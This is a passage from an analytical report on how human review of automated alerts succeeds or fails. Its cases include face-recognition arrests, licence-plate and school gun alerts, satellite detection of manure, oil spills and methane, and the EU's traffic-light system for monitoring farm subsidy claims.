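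An eyewitness who was at the scene can make the same mistake. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Facial recognition had matched her, and the victim had then picked her from a photo line-up. Nobody had described the woman involved as pregnant. A detective who compared Woodruff with the description before asking for a warrant could have ended the case against her.

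Williams settled with Detroit in June 2024 for $300,000 and a stricter rule. Detroit police now need independent evidence linking a person to the crime, such as a phone location or a fingerprint, before they can arrest someone identified by a face match or by a line-up that follows directly from one. This is a better deferral rule than "treat the match as a lead" because it specifies what the detective has to find. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches, and reported that basic checks, such as confirming alibis, would have cleared most of those people.

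### Alerts that demand action within minutes

Police can usually check a number plate alert in seconds, although they often say they have no time to check urgent alerts. One night in 2009, a camera on a San Francisco patrol car read a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7, which matched a stolen vehicle. The officers in the car could not read the plate in their blurry photograph and radioed the alert to others. A sergeant who stopped Green had not compared the whole plate with the alert either, and each side could assume that the other would check. Police handcuffed Green at gunpoint, although she was driving a Lexus and the stolen vehicle was a grey truck. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find the stop unlawful.

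License plate software can read a plate correctly and still match it to the wrong vehicle. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered Brittney Gilliam and four girls out of their car at gunpoint because its plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Aurora agreed to pay $1.9 million in 2024. The alert should have gone to an officer with an instruction to check the plate number, state and type of vehicle before stopping anyone, and to disregard the alert if any of them differed.

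A possible gun at a school is a harder case, because missing a real one could lead to many deaths. If a missed gun is 100 times as bad as a wrongful armed stop, and nobody is available to look at the image, the cost rule supports sending police whenever the chance of a gun is above about 1%. In October 2025, however, people at a school system in Baltimore County, Maryland, did look at an image of a possible gun, and police still came.

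The system, made by Omnilert, searches pictures from 7,000 school cameras. The Baltimore Banner reports that it alerts principals and safety assistants at the school as well as security staff at the central office. On the evening in question it flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had been eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Particle.news' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos*, a summary of other outlets' reports, gives these times:

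| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert flags a possible gun |
| By 7:06 | Safety staff cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports it |
| About 7:23 | Police arrive |

Police said the principal had contacted a school police officer after the safety team cancelled the alert, ArcaMax reported. Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They looked at the picture that had triggered the alert only after the search, and several of them thought it looked more like a bag than a gun, according to WMAR-2 News.

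Human review worked here and took two minutes. The failure came afterwards, because the same alert had gone to several people and one person's decision did not bind the others. The system should have deferred to one named team. Once an alert was cancelled, it should have been withdrawn from every screen, and anyone who disagreed should have had to call that team before calling the police. The picture should also have gone to the officers on their way, who would have had about six minutes to look at it.

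The school system and Omnilert both said the technology had worked as intended. The Baltimore Banner reported that the state's education inspector general later found no bias in the alert and recommended more training. Training would help a principal who doesn't understand what "cancelled" means, but staff are less likely to forget a step that the software enforces. Making the detector less sensitive could cause it to miss more weapons, and an Omnilert system already failed to detect the weapon in a school shooting in Nashville in January 2025.

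### Why these cases cannot give failure rates

Inquiries usually follow large numbers of victims or an especially shocking incident. Suppose two agencies each make a mistake in 1% of the penalties they impose. One penalises 100,000 people, and the 1,000 it penalises wrongly can find each other, hire lawyers and attract reporters. The other penalises 500, and the five it penalises wrongly probably never meet. An inquiry into the first would not show whether large automated systems make mistakes more often than small offices do.

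MiDAS is the exception because the agency rechecked nearly all of its unappealed fraud findings, although it was reviewing its own work. Robodebt's 76% is the share of people whose debts relied on averaging, and some of them may have owed money. The rate of wrongful arrests after face matches is unknown because police forces rarely publish how many searches they run or how many lead to a correct arrest.

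Court records also contain disputed facts and evidence against some of the claimants. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Mendyk admitted misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake. While bankrupt, she and another claimant, Khadija Cole, signed agreements admitting fraud. The judge dismissed a fifth claimant's case for lack of a constitutional injury. In 2023 an appeal court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). A defective procedure can still produce a correct decision in a particular case, and a court can find that officials are not liable for a procedure that harmed people.

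The cases are stronger evidence about how review fails than about how often it fails, because several independent records describe the same faults. Michigan and Australia both treated a person's failure to respond as proof against them. Detroit's contractor and Michigan's examiners both had only the evidence the software had used. An authority can check its own process for these faults without knowing how common they are elsewhere.

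Successful reviews leave much less of a record than failed ones. If the principal at Kenwood High School had accepted the cancellation at 7:06, Allen would have gone home, and no newspaper would have reported the correction. To learn how often people correct the system, an authority has to log its cancelled alerts and dropped cases and recheck a random sample of them along with its penalties.

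## Satellite alerts checked on the ground: manure spreading, oil spills and methane

When an authority sends an inspector to a site flagged by satellite, it learns whether the flag was right. But it learns nothing about the flags it decides not to check, and sometimes the evidence is gone by the time the inspector arrives.

### Two trials of the same detector

The Wisconsin trial of February and March 2023 was really two trials. While the Department of Natural Resources followed up its flags, an advocacy group called the Environmental Law and Policy Center sent 15 volunteers to check flags from the same model. Rothbacher and colleagues report these totals:

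| | Advocacy group | State department |
|---|---|---|
| Flags received | 536 | 533 |
| Flags followed up | 383 | 123 |
| Fields the volunteers could see | 284 | – |
| Manure confirmed | 93 | 64 |
| Violations found | Outside its powers | 11 |

The department took every flag that scored above 0.5 on a permitted field, so its standard of evidence stayed steady while its workload could vary. The group gave each volunteer the five highest-scoring flags within 25 kilometres each time the model ran, whatever the scores were. This kept the workload steady but meant that volunteers also checked 87 flags that scored below 0.5.

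The group found manure in 93 fields, which is 17% of the flags it received, 24% of those it followed up, and 33% of those where volunteers could see the field. The last figure is the most informative because volunteers had to stay on public roads and could not always see the field. Counting unseen fields as having no manure would make the detector look less accurate than it is.

The volunteers drove about 4,300 miles and spent 175 hours on the checks, an average of 27 minutes per visit and nearly two hours per confirmed field. They made 90% of their visits within a day of receiving the flag.

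The volunteers had trouble finding the right place at first, because many fields had no phone signal and the printed sheets they relied on showed only a washed-out winter image with no indication of north. Rothbacher and colleagues then added a compass mark, a road map and a summer photograph. A system that defers a case to a person has to send whatever that person needs to find and judge the site, and the designers learned what that was only by trying it in the field.

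### What the scores meant in the field

The two trials also tested the model's calibration. Both organisations confirmed manure for about 35% of flags scored above 0.8 and below 10% of those scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The scores therefore ranked the flags well, but they were some 45 percentage points too high in both bands and needed recalibrating.

Desk review changed this picture. After staff had removed the flags that looked wrong, specialists confirmed the remaining low-scoring flags just as often as the high-scoring ones. This is more surprising than it sounds. Suppose reviewers keep 90% of real flags and 10% of false ones, whatever the score:

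| | Score of 0.5 to 0.6 | Score above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Real flags in every 100 | 8 | 35 |
| Real flags kept | 7.2 | 31.5 |
| False flags kept | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| Precision after review | 44% | 83% |

If reviewers had the same error rates at every score, they would improve precision everywhere but leave a large gap between high and low scores. To close that gap, Wisconsin's staff must have been better at telling real flags from false ones at low scores. One possible reason is that they were told to keep a flag only if it was more likely than not to be manure, so a faint streak needed more support from the summer photograph than an obvious one did. The false flags with low scores may also have been easier to recognise. However, the trial had only 123 flags to compare, so it could have missed a modest link between score and outcome.

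If the link really vanished, the desk reviewers had already used whatever information the score contained. A specialist deciding which field to visit first would gain little by looking at the score again, and a manager should not use a high score as a reason to overrule a desk reviewer.

### The 410 flags that the department dropped

The researchers calculated the department's precision of 12% by assuming that all 410 flags staff dropped at desk review were false, although no department specialist had visited those fields.

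The other trial allows a rough test of the department's desk review. Both organisations received 57 of the flags, and the department dropped 38 of these. Volunteers visited 24 of the 38 and found manure at eight, which is direct evidence that desk review discarded real cases. The department confirmed manure at ten of the other shared flags, so it missed at least 44% of the known cases among the 57. Rothbacher and colleagues present the overlap as reassurance that the two trials agree, and the trials did mostly agree on the five flags that both followed up.

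The sample is very small, so the true share of manure among dropped flags of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 53%. The volunteers had also received the highest-scoring flags in their areas, which were more likely than average to be real. The two organisations confirmed similar shares of flags at each score, which also makes a very large number of misses less likely. Still, if even 10% of the 410 were real, the detector's precision would be about 20%, so the 12% is best read as a minimum.

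Only one in six confirmed cases of manure spreading was a violation, so the eight dropped fields with real manure might have included one or two. If a missed violation is a tenth as bad as a wrongful penalty, as in the running example, the department's strict desk review may have been sensible. But the department should know how many violations the review misses. Visiting a random 40 of the dropped flags to estimate this would have taken about 18 hours at the volunteers' pace.

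The volunteers also noticed manure that the department would never have heard about. They reported 34 fields that they came across by chance, of which 29 had enough information to locate:

- 14 lay outside the area that the system searched.
- 13 lay inside it, but the model had produced no flag. Only one of these was visible in the available images.
- Two had flags that scored too low for anyone to follow up.

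Lowering the score threshold would therefore have recovered only two of the 29. Most of the misses happened because the system had no image, the image was bad, or the location was outside its search area, and a confidence score cannot show any of these problems. For the 12 fields that were inside the search area but not visible, the system should have reported "no usable image".

Nobody knows the total amount of spreading that winter. For February and March of the previous year, *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* estimated 951 cases across 330 farm locations, by checking samples of the model's predictions at different score levels. The two organisations confirmed manure at about 150 flags in 2023. Although the winters and search areas differed, the field trials probably found only a small part of the spreading.

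### Why most of the manure was legal

In most of the 53 lawful cases, the manure had reportedly been spread before the February ban or came from a farm too small for the ban to cover. The model could not have told these cases from violations using one image, because manure spread on 30 January looks the same on 2 February, and melting snow can uncover it weeks later.

Older images could help with the dates. When the researchers looked back through them for the 27 cases reportedly spread before the ban, they found this:

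| What the earlier images indicated | Cases |
|---|---|
| Spread before the ban | 11 |
| Spread between 30 January and 1 February | 7 |
| Spread in February | 5 |
| Unclear | 4 |

In five cases, the images contradicted the explanation that the department had accepted. These were not necessarily violations, because a small farm might have done the spreading. But the system deferred a question about dates to the specialists without giving them the earlier images from the archive, which could have answered it. They should have had those images alongside the flag when they spoke to the farmer.

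A designer might go further and make the system discard flags for manure that was already visible in January. That would save some wasted trips, but the false flags and the small farms would have remained, and the department's view of the tool would not have changed. Without the 27 cases, 11 of 96 follow-ups (11%) would have found a violation, compared with 9% in the trial.

Ownership is harder to determine. Rothbacher and colleagues cite an analysis of nine Wisconsin counties in which only 3% of livestock operations had the permit that large farms need. The specialists determined ownership by phoning smaller farms and by knowing what the large ones produced. A person with local knowledge should always make that decision, however clear the satellite image is.

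Despite their doubts about the tool, the department's staff thought repeating the exercise every three to five years might remind farmers of the rules. The advocacy group, which wanted to know how much manure was on the snow, legal or not, was much more positive. Rothbacher and colleagues suggest that such a group could do the first field check and pass confirmed cases to the department as complaints. This would spare the department many wasted trips, but a quarter of the fields the volunteers visited were hidden from view, and the volunteers had no authority to question farmers about who had spread the manure.

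### Oil slicks that vanish before anyone arrives

An oil slick may not stay in place for a day or two, as manure on snow usually does. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) has run CleanSeaNet, a service that finds possible spills from space, since 2007. According to EMSA's *CleanSeaNet*, the service mainly uses radar images and automatically alerts the country whose waters are affected. The alert includes EMSA's estimate of the slick's size, a confidence level and any ships or platforms that might be the source. In 2021, 93% of alerts were available within 20 minutes, according to EMSA's *CleanSeaNet service evolution*.

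AI's part in the service is growing. According to EMSA's *Facts & Figures 2025*, the agency began work in 2025 on an AI tool to analyse pollution events. Following up an alert raises the same questions however the software finds the slick, and few enforcement programmes have published as many results as this one.

CleanSeaNet detected 7,513 possible spills in 2023. The European Environment Agency gives the results of 2,464 on-site checks by ship, aircraft or other means:

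| Result of the check | Alerts | Share of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observed | 1,490 | 60% |
| Other substance | 399 | 16% |
| Unknown feature | 377 | 15% |
| Mineral oil | 133 | 5% |
| Natural phenomenon | 65 | 3% |

The share of alerts that are right could be anywhere from 5% to 82%, and the published results do not show where in that range it falls. The 5% figure leaves out the other substances, which can include sewage and garbage. Counting them raises it to 22%, and also leaving out the checks that found nothing raises it to 55%. The figure would be 82% if every "nothing observed" case had been real pollution that dispersed before anybody arrived.

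The meaning of "nothing observed" depends on how long the inspector took. Let p be the chance that an alert is real before the check, and v the chance that a real slick is still visible when the inspector arrives. If the inspector sees nothing, the chance that there was a real slick is:

p(1 − v)/(1 − pv)

Suppose half of all alerts are real, and that 80% of real slicks are still visible after three hours but only 20% after twelve. A check at three hours that finds nothing lowers the chance that the slick was real from 50% to 17%, while one at twelve hours lowers it only to 44%. The running example's cost rule for perfect reviewers makes further review worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above 20%. If every real slick meant a violation by an identifiable ship, that rule would close the case checked early and keep the one checked late open. An authority that records both as "nothing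 observed" loses the information it needs to tell them apart.

When inspectors check an alert late, they should therefore look for a different kind of evidence instead of automatically dismissing the alert. A ship suspected of a discharge will reach a port, where inspectors can compare its oil record book with its tanks and with the waste it has delivered ashore. Those records can be false, but they are still available after the oil has dispersed.

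Even a confirmed oil discharge may be legal. EMSA's *CleanSeaNet* (2024), a data page updated in June 2026, notes that ships may discharge water containing less than 15 parts of oil per million in some areas more than 50 nautical miles from shore. Permitted discharges from oil platforms can also build up into a visible sheen.

### Reconciling the counts

The European Court of Auditors (2025), which audits EU spending and policies, gives figures that seem to conflict with these, mostly because the bodies counted different waters and years. An exclusive economic zone is the area up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a country controls resources such as fish and oil.

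| Waters and period | Alerts | Checked on site | Pollution confirmed, as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All waters covered, 2023 | 7,513 | – | – |
| Exclusive economic zones, 2023 | About 6,000 | 41% | About 9% |
| EU countries' zones, 2023 | 5,088 | – | – |
| EU coastal countries, 2022–2023 | 7,731 | 44% | 7% |

The figure of 6,000 is calculated from the European Environment Agency's statement that 2,464 checks were 41% of detections in these zones. It is higher than the auditors' 5,088, probably because countries outside the EU also use the service. The auditors' 7,731 covers two years, so its closeness to 7,513 is a coincidence. The auditors' confirmed cases must also include substances other than oil, because 7% of 7,731 is about 540, far more than the mineral oil figures would allow.

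Both bodies therefore tell much the same story: countries check fewer than half of the alerts and confirm pollution in fewer than one in ten. The auditors' breakdown by country is more revealing:

| 2022–2023 | Alerts | Checked | Confirmed, share of alerts | Confirmed, share of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 564 | 70% | 30% | 43% |
| Germany | 131 | 90% | 31% | 34% |
| Italy | 1,188 | 88% | 3% | 3% |
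| All EU coastal countries | 7,731 | 44% | 7% | 16% |

Germany and Italy both checked nearly all their alerts, so Germany's higher confirmation rate did not come from choosing the most promising ones. Italy's inspectors may arrive later, use vessels from which a thin slick is hard to see, or record doubtful cases differently. Italian waters may also have more harmless features that trigger alerts. The auditors cite a European Commission assessment that the chance of confirming pollution depends on the time between the image and the check, but they do not give each country's delays. Without those figures, the 3% rate is very weak evidence of how reliable the alerts are. Portugal's results are even weaker evidence because it checked only 2% of its 570 alerts.

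The number of alerts can also change when the amount of pollution does not. Detections rose by more than 58% in 2023, which the European Environment Agency attributes to sharper images that reveal smaller spills. Smaller slicks probably break up sooner, so a better sensor could give inspectors more alerts to check and a larger share where the slick is gone when they arrive. In 2022, Germany did not receive 13% of the images it expected from one satellite, so spills on those days could have gone undetected.

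EMSA now publishes yearly files of detections and countries' feedback up to 2025. In that year the service delivered 8,206 images, and EMSA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) gives its delivery rate as 98%, against a target of 90%. That rate measures whether images reached their users. The agency has no comparable target for how many alerts are correct. It sent drones to help countries verify alerts, which should shorten some of the delays.

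### Making countries explain the alerts they skip

The EU has since changed the rules. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2005/35/EC* (2024), usually known as Directive 2024/3101, requires each coastal country to do three things with CleanSeaNet's high-confidence alerts:

- analyse all of them digitally
- state whether it verified each one, aiming to verify at least 25% a year
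- give its reasons for not verifying an alert.

"High-confidence" alerts are EMSA's Class A alerts for oil and certain liquid chemicals. A country "verifies" an alert by taking any follow-up action to determine whether it corresponds to an illegal discharge, such as a flight over the site, a port inspection or a comparison with other data the country holds.

According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3101*, the directive took effect on 5 January 2025 and countries must put it into national law by 6 July 2027. They have until July 2030, 66 months after it took effect, to meet the three requirements above.

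The 25% aim is modest, because EU countries as a group already checked 44% of all alerts on site and the directive also counts easier forms of verification. The directive's wording is "striving to", so a country that tries and falls short may not be in breach. The aim will matter most in countries such as Portugal. The Commission is supposed to consider higher rates when it reviews the directive.

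The duty to give reasons is the better idea. Until now, an unverified alert could mean that an analyst had recognised a harmless algal bloom, that no aircraft was free, or that nobody had opened the message. Only in the first case had anyone judged the evidence. If a country records "no aircraft" 300 times in a year, it has a capacity problem, and changing the confidence threshold will only hide it. Wisconsin could have applied the same rule to its 410 dropped flags.

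But the directive does not require countries to randomly select any of the alerts they verify. They may pick those closest to an airfield, and the results will then be weak evidence about the rest (the selective-labels problem again). The directive also sets no time limit for a check. The Commission will have to publish the time of verification for each incident that a country confirms, but the required national totals do not cover the timing of checks that found nothing, where delay matters most.

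Delays in checking alerts could distort the coming evaluation of the service. The European Commission (2025) told the auditors that it would judge the reliability of alerts by cross-checking them against confirmed incidents, and that it could start only once reporting becomes mandatory in July 2027. It acknowledged that the timing of the observation and the type of ship or aircraft are extremely important. To account for timing, it needs to collect the delay for every check and compare early checks with late ones. If countries confirm 40% of alerts within three hours and 5% after twelve, the first figure is much closer to the real precision.

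### Methane plumes and the operators who caused them

The person best placed to find a methane leak often works for the company responsible for it, so it is especially important who checks a detection before a notice goes out and who checks the company's response.

The UN Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System looks for very large plumes, mostly from oil and gas sites. Software flags possible plumes in satellite images, and analysts examine each one and try to identify its source before the programme notifies a government or company. Vaughan and colleagues, who built one of the system's AI detectors, reported in *AI for operational methane emitter monitoring from space* (2024) that six months of use had produced 457 detections in 22 countries, 62 of which had led to formal notices. The other 395 may also have been real, since one site can produce many plumes and a notice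 needs a known recipient.

Most notices have gone unanswered, even though analysts checked them first. In November 2024 the UN programme said that governments and companies had responded to about 1% of some 1,200 notices. By October 2025 it put the response rate at 12%. The analysts' work prevents false accusations, but when nobody replies, the case is in effect dropped after time and money have been spent checking it.

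The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided the work differently in the Super Emitter Program, part of its 2024 rules for the oil and gas industry. Under those rules:

1. A private organisation that the EPA has certified detects a release of at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour and reports it within 15 days.
2. The EPA checks that the report is complete and appears accurate, then sends it to the site's operator.
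3. The operator starts an investigation within five days and reports the result within 15.

In 2025 the EPA postponed the programme's implementation until January 2027.

A notice under this programme is not a finding that the operator broke the law, and it shouldn't be, because some large releases are permitted and the detection may have been matched to the wrong site. But the operator investigates itself and has an interest in finding nothing. That result is hard to challenge because the investigation could begin 20 days after the detection, plus however long the EPA takes, and the plume will have blown away by then. A cracked pipe would probably still be leaking, but a release from a valve that was open for an afternoon would have ended.

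The EPA could reduce this problem by asking for evidence that lasts longer than the plume, such as the site's pressure readings, flare records and maintenance logs for the hour the satellite passed. It could also have someone else inspect a random sample of the sites where operators report finding nothing.

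## Payments, taxes and credit decided from satellite images

An inspector who cannot tell whether a dark streak in an image is manure can leave the farmer alone, but when a subsidy office leaves a claim undecided, the claimant does not get paid. The office's deferral policy therefore has to determine who gets the money when the images are inconclusive. EU officials have written down such a policy for farm payments in unusual detail.

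### Five lights for every field

The EU pays farmers largely by the hectare, on conditions such as mowing grassland or growing the crop they declared. National paying agencies used to inspect about 5% of claims through on-the-spot checks (OTSC). In 2018 a change in the law let them monitor every field by satellite instead. *Second discussion document on the introduction of monitoring to substitute OTSC* (Devos, Lemoine and colleagues, 2018) proposed how the new system should reach its decisions. It was non-binding guidance from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service.

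The system follows each field through the season in images from the EU's Sentinel satellites. It looks for signs of farming, which the researchers call markers. For example, a field suddenly becomes less green when the farmer mows it, and bare soil appears after ploughing. Each payment scheme has a list of markers that confirm the claim and another of those that contradict it. One clear sign of farming can be enough for the basic payment, while ploughing on protected grassland counts as a breach.

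Details such as how long barley stays green compared with wheat come from machine learning on earlier years' data. But Devos and colleagues advised caution about letting neural networks decide current claims, because farmers and auditors must be able to follow the reasoning.

The result for each field is one of five "traffic lights":

| Light | Meaning | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The field meets the conditions | The agency pays |
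| Red | The field does not meet them | The farmer can correct the claim or object |
| Yellow | The evidence does not settle it | The system keeps processing |
| Flashing yellow | The system needs more evidence | The farmer sends a photo or document |
| Flashing blue | The case needs judgement | A human expert decides |

Yellow is a form of abstaining and flashing blue is a form of deferring. Flashing yellow is between the two, because the farmer supplies evidence but does not decide the case. It suits questions that can never be settled from satellite images. For instance, durum wheat cannot be reliably identified from the images, so the system can request proof from every farmer who declares it, without first waiting for an inconclusive result.

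### What the error targets would mean

Devos and colleagues set a target for each kind of error. The system should give a red light to no more than 5% of claims that meet the conditions. It should eventually give a green light to no more than 5% of claims that don't, though 10% to 20% would be acceptable at first. Agencies had several years to reach these targets and could start without meeting them.

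The researchers take the first target to mean that fewer than one in 20 farmers found non-compliant should have cause to appeal. That differs from the share of compliant farmers wrongly given a red light, and the difference is large because few claims break the rules. Suppose 100 of 2,000 claims break the rules, and every claim gets either a red or a green light. If the system wrongly gives red lights to 5% of the 1,900 good claims, that is 95 farmers. If it also catches 90% of the bad claims, it correctly gives red lights to another 90. About half the farmers with red lights would then have cause to appeal. To reduce that share to one in 20, the system could give red lights to only about 0.25% of good claims.

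An agency should therefore set a target for the precision of its red lights as well. A wrong red light does less harm than a wrong fine, because the farmer hears about it before the payment date and can respond. The researchers expected wrongly rejected farmers to object, but the evidence on appeals suggests that many would not.

### Paying the small doubts

Some fields remain yellow after the automatic steps and the farmer's evidence. The agency then works out how much money depends on them, adding up every scheme the farmer has claimed under:

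| Money in doubt for one farmer | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Under €50 | Treats the fields as green this year |
| €50 to €250 | Has experts decide a 5% sample of the fields, treats the others as green, and starts those at yellow next year |
| Over €250 | Has an expert decide every case, green or red |

At a hypothetical rate of €200 a hectare, an expert would have to review the case if more than 1.25 hectares were in doubt.

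The expert can ask for a geotagged photo, study the images by eye, search other records or wait for the next update of the land register. A field visit is the last resort. In the JRC's experiments, a trained operator could often settle a case from the same satellite record when the algorithm's result was inconclusive. Deferring to a person can therefore help even without new evidence, if the record contains the answer and the software has failed to extract it.

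Even a visit is sometimes inconclusive. An inspector who arrives in October may find short grass but be unable to tell whether the farmer mowed it in July, as the scheme required, or grazed it in September. The field then gets a green rating for this year and starts the next year at yellow.

The cost rule supports the general idea of basing thresholds on money. If the harm of a wrongful payment equals the amount paid, a perfect review is worth its cost when the probability of a breach is higher than the cost of the review divided by that amount. If an expert check cost €40, it would be worth making when €50 was in doubt only if the claim was more than 80% likely to be wrong. The threshold would fall to 16% for €250 and 4% for €1,000.

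The thresholds don't account for the probability of a breach. A claim with €300 in doubt and a 1% chance of a breach must go to an expert, although the expected overpayment is €3. A claim with €240 in doubt and a 50% chance of a breach will probably not be reviewed, although the expected overpayment is €120. Ranking claims by the amount in doubt multiplied by the probability of a breach would give a better order of priority.

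To do that, an agency first needs to know how often yellow fields break the rules, which it could estimate from the 5% sample. If experts judged 400 randomly chosen fields, they could see whether small orchards fail more often than hay meadows. Devos and colleagues allow agencies to cluster the sample in a few areas to reduce travel, but clustering makes the estimate less reliable because neighbouring fields share weather and farming habits. When experts can judge the fields from images at a desk, they don't need to travel, so there is little reason to cluster.

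### Who gains from the doubt

*Discussion document on the introduction of monitoring to substitute OTSC* (Devos, Fasbender and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the proposal, calls the principle "benefit of the doubt". If the agency has no evidence of a breach that affects the payment, it accepts the farmer's declaration as true. An orchard counts as an orchard even if the satellites never detect pruning, as long as nothing suggests that the farmer has abandoned it. Some schemes are stricter, such as payments tied to a particular crop, which require positive evidence of that crop.

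The farmer gains from this rule, and each taxpayer pays a little for it. If 100,000 farmers each had €50 in doubt and none was entitled to it, taxpayers would lose €5 million in total. Under Robodebt, by contrast, individuals bore the cost of missing evidence.

The rule matters most to people with small fields. Satellite monitoring is less reliable for fields smaller than about 0.3 to 0.5 hectares, and the 2017 document estimates that areas where such fields predominate could make up some 12% of the EU's farmland. Farmers there will get more yellow lights through no fault of their own. Because the thresholds are fixed sums rather than percentages of the claim, most of the doubtful amounts on a very small farm fall below them, and the farmer is spared the paperwork. A large farm with the same share of its land in doubt will soon exceed €250.

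Paying doubtful claims also seems right because wrongly losing €200 affects a farmer more than wrongly paying out €200 affects the EU budget. This argument weakens as the sums grow, which is another reason for having an upper threshold.

### What farmers could learn to exploit

A farmer who falsely claims €240 on a field where satellite images are inconclusive has a 95% chance of avoiding expert review that year. The next year the field starts at yellow, which does not by itself send the case to an expert. If the images are again inconclusive and the agency again samples 5% of such cases, the chance of avoiding review is still 95%. If this continues for five years, the farmer has a 77% chance of never being reviewed by an expert and could collect €1,200.

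An agency could fix this by adding up the money in doubt over successive years, so that the second €240 takes the total over €250 and an expert has to decide. Devos and colleagues already count the money per farmer and not per field, which prevents anyone from splitting one large doubtful amount into several small ones. Two relatives who registered separate farms would still have a €250 allowance each.

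Carrying a doubt forward works well for conditions that last. If a farmer has abandoned a meadow, shrubs will grow and the abandonment will be clear within a few years. The agency can then recover earlier payments. But no image taken next year will show whether the farmer mowed before 15 July this year, so for brief events like this the agency has in effect made a final decision and should record it as one. Late recovery is also risky for farmers, because one who kept no records may face a demand for several years' money at once. An agency that chose to pay despite its doubts should limit how far back it can recover payments.

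Devos and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They call the thresholds a backstop and warn agencies not to use them as an excuse not to monitor low-value fields. The sums are small enough that most farmers would probably not bother. But fields under trees or on steep slopes may be inconclusive every year, and their owners will notice if nobody asks about them.

### The system since 2023

Satellite monitoring became compulsory across the EU on 1 January 2023, according to *Area Monitoring System (AMS)* (2021), a public guide from Ireland's Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine, updated in July 2025. Ireland began with four schemes and extended monitoring to all area-based payments in 2024. Its software assesses about 1.1 million fields, using green, yellow and red flags with much the same meanings as in the JRC proposal.

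Irish farmland is hard to monitor by satellite. Optical images show vegetation better than radar does, but clouds block them, and the department acknowledges that Ireland is unusually cloudy. Radar works through cloud and detects ploughing and harvesting well. It is much worse at detecting mowing and grazing, because some grass is still there afterwards. Most Irish farmland is grass, so radar is weakest on the country's main crop.

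The rules now in force largely let national governments decide how to handle inconclusive cases. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* (2022) contains neither the €50 and €250 thresholds nor the error targets. It lets countries check a case against several kinds of data in turn, so that fewer results are inconclusive, but it has no general rule for the cases that remain unresolved. A farmer with a cloudy field could therefore be paid in one country and questioned in another.

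**Warnings before payment.** Countries must tell farmers when the system finds a breach, so that they can correct or withdraw that part of the claim. Under the amended text of the European Commission's *Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2022/1173 der Kommission* (2022), each country sets the deadline, which must be at least 15 days before the first payment is due. A farmer who declared wheat but sowed barley can change the form. This is probably the design's best feature, because a flag that asks the farmer to respond can be much less precise than one that starts a penalty, and the response gives the agency evidence for improving the system.

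The Commission allows farmers to correct claims without penalty because, it reasons, sanctions do not need to deter anyone when the agency checks every claim. This holds only for breaches that satellites can detect. Where the images are inconclusive, a farmer who makes a false claim risks very little. Countries can limit such claims by sending inspectors to some of these fields, because farmers can no longer amend a claim once they have been told of an inspection.

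Agencies can choose whether to tell farmers about inconclusive (yellow) results. A farmer who knows that a field is yellow can send a photo while the crop is still standing, but repeating the message every year reveals which fields the system cannot assess. The benefit of getting a photo seems to outweigh that risk where the money in doubt is large, since an expert will examine the case anyway. Below the lower threshold, the agency is going to pay, so a message would take up the farmer's time and give useful information only to dishonest farmers.

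**Photos from the farmer.** The regulation has one firm rule about missing evidence. If only a geotagged photo can show that a condition is met and the farmer doesn't send one, the country must treat the condition as not met rather than give the farmer the benefit of the doubt.

There is a reasonable case for this, since the farmer is asking for money and can collect the evidence nearby in a few minutes. Losing a payment for lack of proof is also much milder than the fraud findings that Michigan made against people who did not reply.

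But people can be silent because the tool is too hard to use. In a survey cited in the European Commission's *The Commission continues to simplify the common agricultural policy for EU farmers* (2024), half of the respondents who applied for farm support did not use mobile devices to send photos. Of those who did, about half had problems, such as an app that was hard to use or didn't show whether the photo was good enough. The survey was preliminary, and some of those who didn't use the app may never have needed to.

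The Commission had planned to make countries bring at least 70% of the schemes with photo-only conditions into the system before 2027. After complaints from farmers and governments, it made photos voluntary for countries in 2024. Agriland reports that farmers in Ireland have had the option of sending photos since 2018, and that they or their advisers can now use an app called AgriSnap. Before refusing payment, a country that relies on photos should phone farmers who don't reply and offer them another way to prove the claim, such as a visit.

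The share of yellow fields, which are those the system cannot decide, is the most useful number for judging a deferral policy, but the authorities publish very little about it. Ireland's guide explains the yellow flag without saying how many fields receive one. A JRC presentation on the European Environment Agency's website illustrates the method with an example in which 20 of 1,900 fields, or about 1%, were inconclusive, but this is not a national rate. In Ireland, 1% would be 11,000 fields a year, which a modest team could review, while 10% would be 110,000.

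Agence Europe's *Positive report from European Commission on delivery model for 2023-2027 CAP* summarises the Commission's view that monitoring now operates across the board and allows claims to be verified without farm visits. Such monitoring can still leave many fields yellow, or inconclusive. Each country should publish the number of inconclusive fields under each scheme, and how many of them it eventually paid for, refused or visited.

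### Checking the checker

Each country has to test its system every year on a representative sample of fields, comparing the system's decisions with better images or site visits. This largely avoids the selective-labels problem, because the sample includes fields that the system passed. The 2018 proposal was weaker on this point, suggesting that staff drive a route each week and check 40 to 50 fields, chosen partly for convenience.

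EuroGeographics' *Quality of Sentinel images for CAP monitoring* (2023), a set of slides from an association of European mapping agencies, reports that there are too few confirmed examples of rare crops and none of forbidden practices. Without confirmed examples of a breach, nobody can calculate how often the system misses it. The slides also recommend showing farmers the images behind a decision, which would let them point out errors such as a stack of hay bales identified as a building.

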